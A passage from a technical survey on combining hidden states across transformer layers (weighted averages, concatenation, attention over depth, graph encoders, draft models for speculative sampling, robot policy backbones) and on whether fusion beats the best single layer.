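A weighted average of the layers, h = Σ_l s_l h(l), has only L parameters, and it can nearly select a single layer by putting almost all the weight on it. It is restrictive with a linear readout w, because w · h is the sum of the terms s_l (w · h(l)). The readout therefore uses the same direction w in every layer, although layers often encode the same feature in different directions.

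The residual stream adds a second restriction. Let c(i) be what layer i adds to the stream, so that h(l) = h(0) + c(1) + … + c(l). Substituting this into the average gives

h = h(0) + Σ_i (s_i + s_(i+1) + … + s_L) · c(i)

The sum in brackets never increases as i grows. The average can therefore reduce the weight of what the late layers added, but it cannot give layer 20's addition more weight than layer 10's. Isolating what layer 20 added would require subtracting h(19) from h(20), which is impossible with softmax weights because they are never negative.

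Liu and colleagues (2021) gave each layer of their translation models a whole vector of weights, g_l. The fused vector is the sum of g_l ⊙ h(l), where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. This sum can take one dimension from a low layer and another from a high layer, but it can't move information between dimensions.

Concatenation removes that limit. It joins the L hidden states end to end and multiplies the result by a matrix that brings it back to d dimensions. As ElNokrashy, AlKhamissi and Diab (2022), in *Depth-Wise Attention (DWAtt)*, point out, this is the same as giving each layer its own d × d matrix W_l and adding up the results. Concatenation can subtract one layer from another and read a different direction in each. Its main drawback is the number of parameters, shown here for the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B:

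| Method | Fused vector | Added parameters | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar average | Σ s_l h(l) | L | 32 |
| Per-dimension weights | Σ g_l ⊙ h(l) | L·d | 131,072 |
| Concatenation and projection | Σ W_l h(l) | L·d² | 537 million |
| Attention over layers (DWAtt) | h(L) + Σ a_l v_l | (L+1)·d² + L·d | 554 million |

A reward head needs far fewer weights than the third row suggests because it produces a single score. That score, w · Σ W_l h(l), depends on each layer only through one vector of d numbers, the product of W_l transposed and w. Per-dimension weights can also produce any such set of vectors if they are allowed to be negative. For a linear reward head, 131,072 per-dimension weights can therefore express exactly the same scores as the 537 million weights in the matrices W_l. This equivalence no longer holds if there is normalisation or another nonlinear step between the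 fusion and the head, or if the readout has many outputs.

### Attention over depth

With all of these methods, the mix is the same for every token. Attention over depth lets it vary. It uses the same operation by which a transformer moves information between positions, but applies it to the layers at a single position. A query q is compared with one key k_l per layer, and the resulting weights determine how much of each layer's value v_l enters the fused vector:

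score_l = q · k_l

a_l = exp(score_l) / Σ_j exp(score_j)

h = Σ a_l v_l

Methods differ in where these three ingredients come from. ElNokrashy and colleagues' DWAtt is an add-on for pretrained models. *OmniFusion* (Koneru, Huck and Niehues, 2025) tested a version of attention in a translation system that takes speech and images as input. *Attention Residuals* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changed the transformer itself, so that every layer attends to the outputs of the layers below.

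| Method | Query | Keys | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| DWAtt | Computed from the last layer | One learned vector per layer number | Transformed hidden states, normalised |
| OmniFusion's attention version | Linear map of the mean of the chosen layers | Hidden states, not normalised | Hidden states, not normalised |
| Attention Residuals | One learned vector for each layer that reads | Layer outputs, normalised | Layer outputs, not normalised |

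To form the query, DWAtt passes h(L) through a small network, adds the output to h(L), and applies a function that makes every entry positive. The keys depend only on the layer number, so the weights for a token depend only on its final hidden state. A separate small network transforms each layer's hidden state, layer normalisation rescales the result, and DWAtt adds the weighted sum to h(L). Choosing the weights from h(L) fits awkwardly with the argument against the last layer. If h(L) contains no readable sign that layer 20 has something useful, DWAtt cannot raise layer 20's weight for that token.

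OmniFusion's attention version averages the chosen layers and multiplies the average by a learned matrix to get the query, so every chosen layer influences the attention weights. Attention Residuals uses a learned query vector that is the same for all tokens, but the weights still vary between tokens because the keys do.

The length of the keys matters because a dot product equals the vectors' lengths multiplied by the cosine of the angle between them. In standard transformers, hidden states grow with depth, roughly in proportion to the number of layers below according to Chen and colleagues. Deeper layers therefore have to produce larger outputs to remain influential. A late hidden state ten times as long as an early one gets a score ten times as large at the same angle, and softmax then exponentiates the difference. Attention Residuals avoids this with RMSNorm, which divides each key by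 the root mean square of its entries. DWAtt doesn't have this problem because its keys do not contain hidden states.

### A worked example with three layers

Suppose a model has three layers and two-dimensional hidden states, and that the query for one token is q = (0, 2). The hidden states of that token have lengths 1, 2 and 10. The table shows the scores and weights with the raw hidden states as keys, and then with each key divided by its length:

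| Layer | Hidden state | Score, raw key | Weight, raw key | Score, normalised key | Weight, normalised key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.00001 | 0 | 0.085 |
| 2 | (0, 2) | 4 | 0.0003 | 2 | 0.631 |
| 3 | (8, 6) | 12 | 0.9997 | 1.2 | 0.284 |

Layer 2's vector points in the same direction as the query, but with raw keys it gets almost no weight because layer 3's vector is five times as long. The fused vector is (8.00, 6.00), which is the last layer's vector.

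With normalised keys, layer 2 gets the most weight. For layer 3, for instance, the normalised key is (0.8, 0.6), the score is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, and the weight is e^1.2 / (e^0 + e^2 + e^1.2) = 3.32 / 11.71. If the values are the original hidden states, the fused vector is

0.085 · (1, 0) + 0.631 · (0, 2) + 0.284 · (8, 6) = (2.35, 2.96)

Measured by length, layer 3 still contributes more than twice as much to this vector as layer 2, even though it has less than half the weight. DWAtt also normalises the values, which here gives (0.31, 0.80), much closer to the query's direction.

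A long key can also receive almost no weight. If the query were (0, −2), layer 3 would have a raw score of −12 and practically no weight. In both cases the key's length makes the weights extreme, so the layers are barely mixed. OmniFusion can make this worse because it forms the query from the mean of the hidden states, and a long hidden state dominates that mean. The mean of these three vectors is (3, 2.67). If the learned matrix left it unchanged, the raw scores would be 3, 5.3 and 40.

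### Attention, gates and concatenation in practice

ElNokrashy and colleagues tested fusion on RoBERTa large, a 24-layer encoder, with its weights frozen. They trained it to label names in news text using 8 to 128 examples per class. Their baseline added two new transformer layers on top of the last layer, for about as many extra parameters as fusion. With 128 examples per class and the longest training, concatenation beat this baseline by 3.7 points of F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, and DWAtt beat it by 5.3 points. With 8 examples per class, concatenation learned quickly and DWAtt did not, so attention seems to need more data before its flexibility helps.

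They also fine-tuned the models to fill in masked words, the task RoBERTa was pretrained on. Fusion did not improve perplexity (lower is better), which was 2.90 for the unmodified model, 2.91 with DWAtt and 3.44 with concatenation. This fits the broader version of premise 1, that the last layer already suits tasks resembling pretraining.

Koneru and colleagues found that a gate, which is simpler than attention, worked better in OmniFusion. OmniFusion passes hidden states from a frozen model, Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, to a separate translation model. For each token, the gate concatenates the hidden states of the first, middle and last layers, maps them to three numbers and turns those into weights with softmax. With the same three layers, the gate scored 87.1 on an automatic measure of translation quality from English to German, against 87.0 for attention. From Japanese to Russian it scored 82.0 against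 68.8, although the fusion training had included no Japanese speech. Normalisation may be part of the reason, though Koneru and colleagues did not test this. The gate has separate weights for each layer and can learn to offset a hidden state with a large norm, while attention applies the same query to every layer.

More layers did not help. When the gate combined all layers of Qwen2.5-Omni, the Japanese to Russian score fell to 69.3.

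The trained gate gave the last layer a low weight, which Koneru and colleagues take as a sign that its hidden states are less useful for translation. The weight alone is weak evidence, because the gate multiplies hidden states that are not normalised, so a long vector can contribute a lot even with a small weight. Their preliminary experiments with a different pair of models are more convincing. Passing on only the middle layer scored 86.0 from English to German, compared with 83.0 for only the last layer. From Chinese to German, with no Chinese speech in training, the scores were 80.6 and 54.1.

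### Layers as nodes in a graph

DWAtt builds its weights around the last layer. Ulanovski, Blyachman and Bechler-Speicher (2026), in *Improving LLM Final Representations with Inter-Layer Geometry*, treat all layers alike. They average each layer's hidden states over the tokens of a text and make each average a node in a graph. A graph neural network then lets connected nodes exchange information for one or two rounds. In each round, node v collects messages from its neighbours and updates its own vector:

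m_v = Σ_u M(h_v, h_u)

h_v ← U(h_v, m_v)

The sum runs over the neighbours u of v, and M and U are learned functions that all nodes share. The fused representation is the sum or average of the node vectors after the last round.

The first version connects every pair of layers. The second, the Cayley-Encoder, uses a sparser graph whose nodes correspond to 2 × 2 matrices of whole numbers modulo n with determinant 1. Each node is connected to the four nodes reached by multiplying its matrix by one of four fixed matrices, and the number of steps between any two nodes grows only logarithmically with the size of the graph. For Llama 3 8B, which has 33 vectors counting the embedding, the smallest suitable graph has 48 nodes and 96 connections, compared with 528 connections in the first version. The 15 spare nodes start at zero and only pass messages on. Both versions add about 1.2 million parameters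 to this model.

The table averages the published results over four frozen models: Pythia 410M, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B. The first column of scores covers five classification tasks. The second is 100 times the correlation with human ratings of how similar two sentences are.

| Representation | Classification accuracy | Sentence similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 55.2% | 37.7 |
| Small network trained on the last layer | 79.8% | 35.4 |
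| Learned scalar average | 56.0% | 41.6 |
| DWAtt | 82.8% | 48.6 |
| Graph with all layers connected | 87.7% | 57.7 |
| Cayley-Encoder | 87.9% | 59.8 |

Ulanovski and colleagues emphasise the average gain of 33 points over the last layer in classification. But a small network trained on the last layer alone recovers three quarters of this gain, so most of what the plain last-layer baseline missed was present in that layer and needed a stronger readout. For sentence similarity, the extra network doesn't help, and the gain seems to depend on other layers. The scalar average scores low, which is consistent with its theoretical limits.

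The comparison with DWAtt needs some caution because Ulanovski and colleagues projected the hidden states down to 256 dimensions before applying DWAtt, to save parameters, and because each result comes from a single run. The shape of the graph made little difference to classification, where random graphs with four neighbours per node did about as well as Cayley graphs. On sentence similarity, the random graphs did worse in 22 of 24 comparisons.

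How the Cayley-Encoder handles tokens can matter more than how it handles layers. Its accuracy at recognising emotions with Gemma 2 rose from 69.6 to 89.7 percent when it gave every token at every layer its own node instead of averaging over tokens first.

All layers of Gemma 2 contributed about equally to the Cayley-Encoder's predictions, according to an attribution method, and telling the network which layer each node came from did not generally help. Neither result suggests a special role for upper-intermediate layers. However, the encoder's design may partly explain the even spread, because it applies the same functions to every node and weights all layers equally in the final step.

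### Draft models that read several depths

The clearest practical success of layer fusion is in speeding up text generation. In speculative sampling, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large target model checks them all in one pass. The acceptance rule guarantees that the output follows the target model's distribution, so the draft model affects only speed. Speculative sampling is therefore a good test of what information hidden states contain about future tokens, since the target model accepts more tokens when the predictions are better.

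Earlier versions of EAGLE gave the draft model the target model's final hidden states. Li, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *EAGLE-3* that these states are limited because they are tied to the next token, which the target has already chosen when drafting starts, while the draft model has to predict the token after that. EAGLE-3 therefore takes hidden states from a low, a middle and a high layer of the target, concatenates them and projects the result back to the original width. A single transformer layer then uses this vector and the embedding of the chosen token to predict the token that follows it.

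This required another change first. EAGLE had trained its draft model to imitate the target's final hidden states as well as to predict tokens, and EAGLE-3 drops the imitation. An ablation on Llama 3.1 8B separates the two changes. Speedup is relative to ordinary generation, and the accepted length is the average number of tokens per check:

| Version | Speedup, conversation | Accepted length | Speedup, mathematics | Accepted length |
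|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAGLE-2 | 3.16× | 4.05 | 3.39× | 4.24 |
| Without imitation, last layer only | 3.82× | 5.37 | 3.77× | 5.22 |
| With three fused layers | 4.40× | 6.13 | 4.48× | 6.23 |

Fusion adds about 0.8 tokens per check in conversation and 1.0 in mathematics. This supports the claim that lower layers hold readable information about later tokens that the last layer lacks. It doesn't show that this information is in the upper-intermediate layers, because EAGLE-3 reads the second layer, the middle layer and the layer three below the top. In a 32-layer model, these are layers 2, 16 and 29, at 6, 50 and 91 percent depth. The ablation also has no version that reads a single intermediate layer, and the fused version has more inputs and an extra projection.

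Yang, Rao and Chandra (2026), in *HAWK*, replace these fixed positions with a choice based on how similar the layers are. They record the hidden states of two layers for the same n tokens, put them in the rows of matrices X and Y, centre the columns and compute

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The measure, called centred kernel alignment, is 1 if the two layers arrange the tokens in the same way, up to rotation and scale. HAWK divides the model into an early, a middle and a late region so that layers resemble those in their own region more than those in others. Within each region it repeatedly adds the layer that best represents the ones not yet covered, and stops when the improvement is small. A learned scalar average combines the chosen layers in each region, and concatenation combines the three results.

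Large values in late layers also caused problems here. From the twelfth layer onward in SmolVLM-256M, a small vision-language model, a single dimension accounts for most of the variance, and CKA between neighbouring layers was 1.000 almost up to the last layer. Yang and colleagues had to remove the 32 dimensions with the highest variance before CKA could distinguish these layers.

In HAWK's ablation on this model, EAGLE-3's three layers gave an average accepted length of 3.05 tokens. Nine evenly spaced layers with learned weights raised it to 3.17, and ten layers chosen by similarity raised it to 3.24. The ten layers still reached 3.21 with equal weights, so most of the gain came from using more layers and little from learning the weights. The speedup rose only from 2.07 to 2.11. HAWK's full improvement over EAGLE-3 is larger, from 3.32 to 4.08 tokens after longer training, but it also reflects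 a new training loss and compressed image features.

CKA measures whether a layer differs from others, not whether the difference is useful, so random noise would also look distinctive. Selecting layers by CKA suits draft models because they can learn during training to ignore unhelpful inputs, but it gives a developer no reason to attach a reward head to the selected layers.

### Fusion trained into the model

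All the methods above except Attention Residuals can work on a frozen model. They make existing information easier to read but can't make the model compute anything new. They also usually operate on one token position at a time, so a fused reward head on the last token cannot recover information found only at earlier positions. ElNokrashy and colleagues recommend extra transformer layers or fine-tuning for tasks that need new connections between tokens.

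Fine-tuning may also remove the need for fusion. When ElNokrashy and colleagues trained all of RoBERTa's weights, models with and without fusion performed similarly, and all of them beat every frozen version. Reward models are usually fine-tuned, so results from frozen models may overstate how much fusion would help them. In contrast, Ulanovski and colleagues report that their encoders on frozen models mostly beat LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small matrices added to the weights. But some of their LoRA runs look poorly tuned. On one classification task, Gemma 2 scored lower with LoRA (56.8 percent) than with the plain last layer (62.2 percent).

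Attention Residuals goes further and builds the selection of layers into pretraining. Chen and colleagues belong to the Kimi Team, which develops the Kimi language models. Attention Residuals replaces the plain sum of the residual stream with a learned weighting:

h_l = Σ_i a_(i→l) v_i

a_(i→l) = exp(w_l · RMSNorm(v_i)) / Σ_j exp(w_l · RMSNorm(v_j))

Here v_0 is the embedding, v_i is the output of layer i alone, and w_l is the learned query of layer l. Each attention step and each feed-forward step counts as a layer. Because the method mixes individual outputs rather than running sums, it can emphasise one late layer without also emphasising the layers before it, which ELMo's average cannot do in a transformer. All queries start at zero, so training begins with an equal average. The method adds parameters for one query and one normalisation per layer.

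Storing every layer's output takes a lot of memory in a large model, so Chen and colleagues also developed a block version, which adds up the outputs within each group of layers as usual and applies attention only to the group totals. They pretrained a model with 54 layers in nine groups on 1.4 trillion tokens. It has 48 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for each token. It scored higher than a standard model trained in the same way on 14 of 15 benchmarks and the same on the other. The gain was 1.1 points on the general knowledge test MMLU, 3.6 on competition mathematics and 7.5 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The last figure is the least certain, since GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions.

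In a series of smaller models, the block version reached the same loss as standard models that used 1.25 times as much computing power. It slowed training by less than 4 percent and generation by less than 2 percent. Memory is a larger problem. With eight groups and a text of 128,000 tokens, the stored totals take up 15 gigabytes, which the developers reduced to under 0.3 gigabytes per device by splitting the text across devices and processing it in pieces.

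In ablations on a smaller model, the standard design had a validation loss of 1.766 and full Attention Residuals had 1.737. Learned weights that ignore the input gave 1.749, more than half of the improvement. Removing key normalisation from the full version gave 1.743, so outputs with large norms do distort the weights, but training can compensate for much of the distortion. Computing the query from the current hidden state lowered the loss from 1.737 to 1.731, but it added a d × d matrix per layer and slowed generation. In the block version, using separate weights for 16 groups of dimensions made the loss slightly worse, which gives little reason to expect per-dimension weights to help in this setting.

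Training the fusion along with the model also changes what the layers learn. Gradients now reach each earlier layer's output through that output's learned weight, and Chen and colleagues found that they were spread more evenly over depth than in the standard model, where the lowest layers received far larger gradients. But the loss is still next-token prediction, so premise 1 applies to this model's last layer too. We therefore can't infer from lower loss and better benchmark scores whether a reward head on that layer would work better.

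## Combined layers compared with the best single layer

Fusion studies usually compare combined layers with the last layer. A gain over that baseline could come from combining layers or just from including one that is better than the last, and only a comparison with the best single layer would show which. In the most thorough such comparison, from robotics, the best single layer usually outperformed the combined layers.

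### Conflicting claims about robot policies

A vision-language-action policy takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a short series of movements. A pretrained vision-language model, the backbone, processes the images and text, and a large readout, the action head, turns the backbone's hidden states into movements. The developer has to choose which layers the action head reads.

Developers have reached opposite conclusions about which layers to use. The humanoid robot model in *GR00T N1* (2025) reads layer 12 of 24 because its developers found that a middle layer gave faster and more successful policies than the last one. In *VLA-Adapter* (2025), a middle layer also beat a deep one when the action head read ordinary hidden states, but deep layers were better for "action queries", extra tokens that the developers train from scratch. Using all layers generally beat using one.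 In *ABot-M0* (2026), however, the last layer beat intermediate layers as well as a combination of the last sixteen. Its backbone had already trained on a large amount of robot data.

*The Layer Mystery of VLA* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this evidence is too limited to settle the question. GR00T N1's developers published no table to support their claim, and ABot-M0's developers compared only three broad ranges of depth. VLA-Adapter's best single layer beat the runner-up by only 1.4 points. As far as Liu and colleagues could tell, every study trained each configuration only once.

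The random seed, which sets the action head's initial weights and the order of the training data, can change the success rate by more than such gaps. In an extreme case from the paper's experiments, one configuration succeeded in 43, 98 and 55 percent of trials with three different seeds. For the best single layers, the standard deviation between seeds ranged from 0.3 to 5.3 points. If it is 3 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 4.2 points, so a gap of 1.4 points is almost no evidence of which layer is better.

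### A test of 54 combinations

Liu and colleagues used three frozen backbones: Cosmos-Reason2-2B and Qwen3-VL-2B, with 28 layers each, and ABot-M0's pretrained backbone, with 36. They measured success on two simulated benchmarks, LIBERO (40 tasks) and CALVIN (27 tasks). First they trained a separate action head on each layer, with three seeds each, which took 552 training runs.

They then tested three fusion methods adapted from earlier robot policies. VLA-Adapter's method gives each of the action head's eight cross-attention steps its own backbone layer. BEHAVIOR's method lets each of these steps read a learned weighted mix of eight layers. APT's method feeds in 16 layers one after another, using a learned gate to add each one to the action head's own representation of the images and text. They ran each method on three different sets of layers: evenly spaced layers, the last layers, and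 the layers with the best individual scores. With three backbones and two benchmarks, this made 54 configurations, each run with three seeds.

Fusion scored below the best single layer in 47 of the 54. The table averages the published differences, in percentage points, over the six pairings of backbone and benchmark:

| Layers combined | APT | VLA-Adapter | BEHAVIOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best individual layers | −2.6 | −4.3 | −5.0 |
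| Evenly spaced layers | −6.3 | −16.8 | −12.2 |
| Last layers | +1.9 | −17.1 | −20.6 |

The large losses in the bottom row are mostly due to the choice of layers. The last eight layers included the best single layer in only one of the six pairings, ABot on LIBERO, where both eight-layer methods matched its score. The top row is the fairest test because its sets always included the best single layer. Fusion still scored lower than that layer in 17 of 18 cases, by an average of 4 points.

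Part of that loss is probably due to selection bias, as in the embedding benchmarks, because Liu and colleagues used the same runs to choose the best layer and to report its score. If ten layers were equally good and individual runs had a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest of the ten three-run averages would be about 2.7 points above the true value. The experiment is therefore better evidence that fusion didn't help than that it did harm.

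The conclusion depends on the baseline. In the same experiments, combining the best individual layers beat the last layer by an average of almost 14 points, so fusion would have looked like a large success if the last layer had been the only baseline.

### Gains from the action head

APT accounts for five of the seven exceptions, including the largest, a gain of 20.7 points with ABot on CALVIN. But APT also changes the action head. The standard head queries the backbone's hidden states through cross-attention, while APT's head processes image, text, robot state and movements in a single stream.

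To separate the effect of APT's new head from the effect of fusing different layers, Liu and colleagues gave the head 16 copies of the same layer. With ABot on CALVIN, this version beat the standard head at every depth, and its best layer beat all three APT fusions. The new head alone therefore added more than 20 points, and fusing different layers added nothing. They ran this control only for ABot on CALVIN, which covers three of the five APT exceptions. The other two were gains of 2.9 and 0.6 points, neither statistically significant.

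The remaining exceptions were differences of 0.2 and 0.0 points with ABot on LIBERO, where success rates were already above 98 percent. *FocusVLA* (2026) supports the emphasis on the action head. It found that how a policy used visual information limited performance more than the quality of the visual features did.

### The best layer moves

A single layer is only a good alternative if developers can find it. The best one varied widely:

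| Benchmark | Backbone | Best layer | Relative depth | Success, best layer | Success, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | Cosmos | 15 of 28 | 54% | 76.3% | 62.9% |
| LIBERO | Qwen | 3 of 28 | 11% | 76.8% | 55.6% |
| LIBERO | ABot | 31 of 36 | 86% | 98.4% | 96.6% |
| CALVIN | Cosmos | 11 of 28 | 39% | 64.4% | 39.6% |
| CALVIN | Qwen | 16 of 28 | 57% | 64.7% | 36.0% |
| CALVIN | ABot | 12 of 36 | 33% | 66.1% | 48.8% |

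The last layer never scored highest, but the best layer was in the upper-intermediate range in only three of six cases. Qwen's best layer moved from layer 3 to layer 16 when the benchmark changed. Some of this variation may be noise, since several layers often had similar scores.

The results suggest that each earlier claim could be right about its own backbone. Like GR00T N1, Cosmos worked best with a layer near the middle. On LIBERO, ABot did almost as well with its last layer as with its best. This fits ABot-M0's preference for the last layer and the broader version of premise 1, that the last layer suits tasks resembling pretraining. But on CALVIN, ABot's last layer was 17 points worse than its best, so robot pretraining did not make the last layer a good choice on every benchmark.

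### Choosing a layer with InfoNCE

Training an action head on every layer took 94 to 153 GPU-hours for each backbone-benchmark pair. Liu and colleagues looked for a test that needed less compute and found that InfoNCE, a loss based on a matching task, predicted success most consistently.

The task uses recorded demonstrations. A small network, the critic, gets one recorded series of movements, a, and the hidden states z from N different moments, of which only one, z_y, belongs to those movements. The critic gives each candidate a score s(z_i, a) and trains to pick the right one:

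loss = −E[log( exp s(z_y, a) / Σ_i exp s(z_i, a) )]

layer score = log N − loss

Liu and colleagues trained a critic for each layer, measured its loss on held-out examples and chose the layer with the highest score. With N = 512, a critic that guesses at random has a loss of 6.24, which gives the layer a score of 0. A critic that always assigns the right candidate a probability of 50 percent has a loss of 0.69, which gives a score of 5.55.

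They measured the quality of a choice by its regret, the number of percentage points by which the chosen layer's success rate fell short of the best layer's:

| Rule | Average regret | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the last layer | 17.89 | 28.7 |
| Highest InfoNCE score | 3.71 | 8.8 |
| Always take layer 16 | 3.28 | 8.3 |
| Always take layer 15 | 3.50 | 6.4 |

Choosing a layer with InfoNCE removed most of the regret from using the last layer and took 9 to 33 times less computing time than the full search. But always using layer 15 or 16 worked slightly better. Liu and colleagues picked these two layers after seeing all six full searches, so the comparison favours the fixed layers, and a new backbone could require a different one. Still, most of the benefit came from avoiding the top layers, and a developer without the resources for a search could get much of it by starting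 with a layer near the middle.

Two entropy measures from research on text embeddings were less reliable than InfoNCE, whose rank correlation with success across layers ranged from +0.36 to +0.94. For dataset entropy, the correlation was +0.77 in one pairing and −0.83 in another, so a developer would not know whether to choose a layer with a high or a low value. For prompt entropy, it was always negative but ranged from −0.82 to −0.03.

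The layer score is also a lower bound on the mutual information between hidden states and movements. Mutual information can't increase with depth, but the measured scores rose and fell with depth in roughly the same way as the policies' success rates. Liu and colleagues estimate that using only 512 candidates lowers the score by less than 10 percent, which is too little to explain this pattern.

They propose an explanation based on the information bottleneck. Let X be the input, A the movements and Z the hidden states. They prove that a bottleneck objective for the matching task has the same optimum as one for predicting movements:

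maximise I(Z;A) − α · I(Z;X|A)

The second term penalises information about the input that is unrelated to the movements. The proof shows that the two tasks can favour the same kind of representation, but it doesn't show that either training process optimises this objective. If every layer preserves the whole input, both terms are equal at every depth, so the objective cannot rank the layers.

Usable information is a simpler explanation. The critic is a small network trained on a few thousand examples, and it scores a layer highly if it can easily extract what distinguishes one movement from another. The action head relies on the same information and also has limited capacity. The estimate of less than 10 percent assumes an ideal critic, so it doesn't include information that a real critic fails to extract.

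### The shallowest-layer theorem

Liu and colleagues also prove that a set of layers C carries exactly as much information as its shallowest layer, m. Z(m) denotes the hidden states of all positions after layer m, and Z(C) denotes the joined hidden states of all layers in C.

Z(m) determines the hidden states of every higher layer in the set, so the data processing inequality gives one half of the result:

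I(Z(C); A) ≤ I(Z(m); A)

Conversely, Z(m) is one of the parts of Z(C), so anyone who has Z(C) can simply read it off. This gives

I(Z(m); A) ≤ I(Z(C); A)

Both can hold only if the two quantities are equal. Repeating the argument with the movements A held fixed shows that I(Z(C); X|A) = I(Z(m); X|A), so the set also carries the same amount of irrelevant information as its shallowest layer. The theorem covers any fusion method, because averaging or projecting the layers cannot retain more information than joining them.

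Liu and colleagues use the theorem to explain why fusion rarely beats the best single layer, but it explains less than it seems to. It also implies that layer 1 carries at least as much information as any other layer or combination, yet layer 1 was never the best choice. Nor did fusion perform like its shallowest layer, which it outscored in 28 of the 54 configurations, in one case by 60 points. Liu and colleagues accept that the theorem doesn't account for how easily a readout can decode the information, and that fusion may make decoding easier. It did so for the RRXOR belief states, which a linear regression could recover only from all layers joined together.

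The theorem also requires the hidden states of all positions. Liu and colleagues' action heads read the full sequence, but a standard reward head reads only the last token, and at a single position two layers together can carry information that neither has alone. Suppose a text consists of two random bits, a and b, and the hidden state at the second position is b after layer 1 and the XOR of a and b after layer 2, because attention has brought in the first bit. Neither state alone gives any information about a, since b is independent of a and the XOR is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever a is. Together they determine a. For a reward head on the last token, fusion could therefore add information in the strict sense, but only experiments can show how much.

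### Image classifiers that gain from fusion

The theorem also does not apply to *Vertical Fusion* (Di Salvo, Rai and colleagues, 2026), because it uses only the summary token of an image model. The method joins this token's hidden states from all 12 layers of a frozen DINOv2 model and trains a network to compress them into 256 numbers for a classifier. Its average accuracy on 16 datasets was 91.4 percent, compared with 89.5 percent for a small network trained on the best single layer.

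The fused version also had a much larger readout. A readout of the same design reached 90.7 percent when Di Salvo and colleagues gave it only the last layer. This suggests that about 1.2 points of the 1.9-point gain came from the larger readout and 0.7 from the other layers. More than two thirds of the 0.7 points came from two datasets, traffic signs and aircraft models, where accuracy rose by more than 4 points. They did not test the larger readout on the best intermediate layer alone, so even those gains might not require several layers.

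The motivation for fusion was that small networks trained on lower layers correctly classified 18 to 76 percent of the images that the last layer got wrong. An image counts if any of the 11 lower layers gets it right, so some successes are likely by chance. With ten classes, 11 independent random guesses would include the right answer 69 percent of the time, and the figures for the four ten-class datasets were 67 to 76 percent. The evidence is stronger for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The lower layers corrected 18 percent of the errors there, while random guesses would correct about 1 percent. However, using these corrections would require a way to choose the right layer for each image.

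The choice of layers made little difference. Average accuracy on nine of the harder datasets was 85.6 percent with all layers, 85.3 percent with the upper half and 84.7 percent with every second layer. In a 24-layer version of the model, using the upper half worked as well as using all layers.

*Beyond Semantic Priors* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in detecting manipulated images. Its detector, CoRIT, uses a frozen 24-layer CLIP model, trained to match images with captions. That training favours features that describe what an image shows, but the traces of a good forgery may be unrelated to its content. Joining layer 18 to the last layer, without CoRIT's other components, raised the average AUROC on four test sets from 78.6 to 82.3 on a 100-point scale. The complete detector scored 86.9 with layer 10, 88.1 with layer 16, 88.9 with layer 18 and 88.2 with layer 20.

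This supports adding an intermediate layer to the last one, but the ablation includes no detector that reads only layer 18. Another of their measurements suggests that a single lower layer is worth testing. They trained classifiers with an optimiser that perturbs the weights and recorded how large the perturbation could be before training failed. For one subtle type of forgery, the limit fell from 0.57 at layer 5 to 0.04 at layer 15 and 0.01 at the last layer, so the forgery seems much easier to learn from the lower layers of the unmodified model.

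### Feeding a hidden state back into a model

Layer choice can also matter little in one model and a great deal in another. Liu, Min and Cheng (2026), in *Latent Thoughts Tuning*, train language models to insert extra steps in their reasoning wherever their next token is uncertain. At these steps, the model receives a vector as input instead of a token:

input = 0.6 · h(l) + 0.4 · e

Here h(l) is the previous position's hidden state at a chosen layer, and e is an average of token embeddings weighted by the model's next-token probabilities. The method combines one layer with a prediction rather than combining several layers.

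In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, accuracy on mathematical problems hardly depended on the layer. In one with 8 billion, average accuracy across the four test sets was 68.8 percent with the last layer, 68.5 percent with the second-to-last and 59.1 percent with the third-to-last. The drop was uneven, from 72.2 to 49.3 percent on one test set but only from 58.1 to 57.8 percent on another. The published results don't show how much accuracy varies between training runs, and the robot experiments suggest that one bad run could produce such a drop.

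If the drop is real, it may be specific to this use of hidden states. The vector has to work as an input to the bottom of the network, which normally receives token embeddings. Liu, Min and Cheng suspect that intermediate hidden states are harder for larger models to use in that position. A separate readout avoids this problem because it can learn to use whatever format a layer provides.

### Requirements for a fair comparison

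A fair test of fusion has to give the single layer an equally strong readout. Feeding copies of one layer into the fusion module, as in the APT control, keeps the architecture and parameter count the same. The test should do this for intermediate layers as well as the last one, which the ablations in Vertical Fusion, CoRIT and EAGLE-3 did not.

As with probes, the layers should be chosen on different data from the data used for the final score. The single layer and the combination should also get the same number of attempts.

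Each configuration then needs enough training runs to detect a difference of the expected size. If runs vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, three runs per configuration can reveal a difference of about 5 points at two standard errors. Detecting a 2-point difference would take about 18 runs each. Differences too small to detect in one configuration can still become clear across many, so the overall pattern in the robot study is more convincing than most of its individual results.

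Using a single intermediate layer can also take less compute than combining layers. A robot policy that uses only layer 15 of 28 can skip the 13 layers above it, whereas a combination that includes the last layer has to run all 28. A reward model that only scores text could save compute in the same way.

For reward models, the comparison should also include fine-tuning, because fusion had no clear advantage in ElNokrashy and colleagues' experiments when the model was fine-tuned. Fine-tuning could also change which single layer is best. Liu and colleagues kept their backbones frozen and leave this question to future work.

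## Losses applied at intermediate layers

Premise 4 holds that signals applied at upper-intermediate layers train better models. Intermediate losses test this directly. The total training loss then has the form

L = L_final + λ · Σ L_l

The sum runs over the chosen layers, and λ sets the weight of their losses relative to the usual loss at the top. *Where Should a Diffusion Transformer Meet Its Teacher?* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites *Deeply-Supervised Nets*, a 2015 paper on image classifiers, as an early example. Researchers have since applied such losses to language models, image generators and robot policies. They report improvements in many of these experiments, but the best depth often lies outside the upper-intermediate range and can change during training.

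### The cost of an early answer

The simplest intermediate loss for a language model applies the output matrix W to layer l and trains the result to predict the right token. If softmax(W · h(l)) gives token j the probability p_j, the log-probability of the right token o rises fastest when the hidden state moves in the direction

w_o − Σ_j p_j w_j

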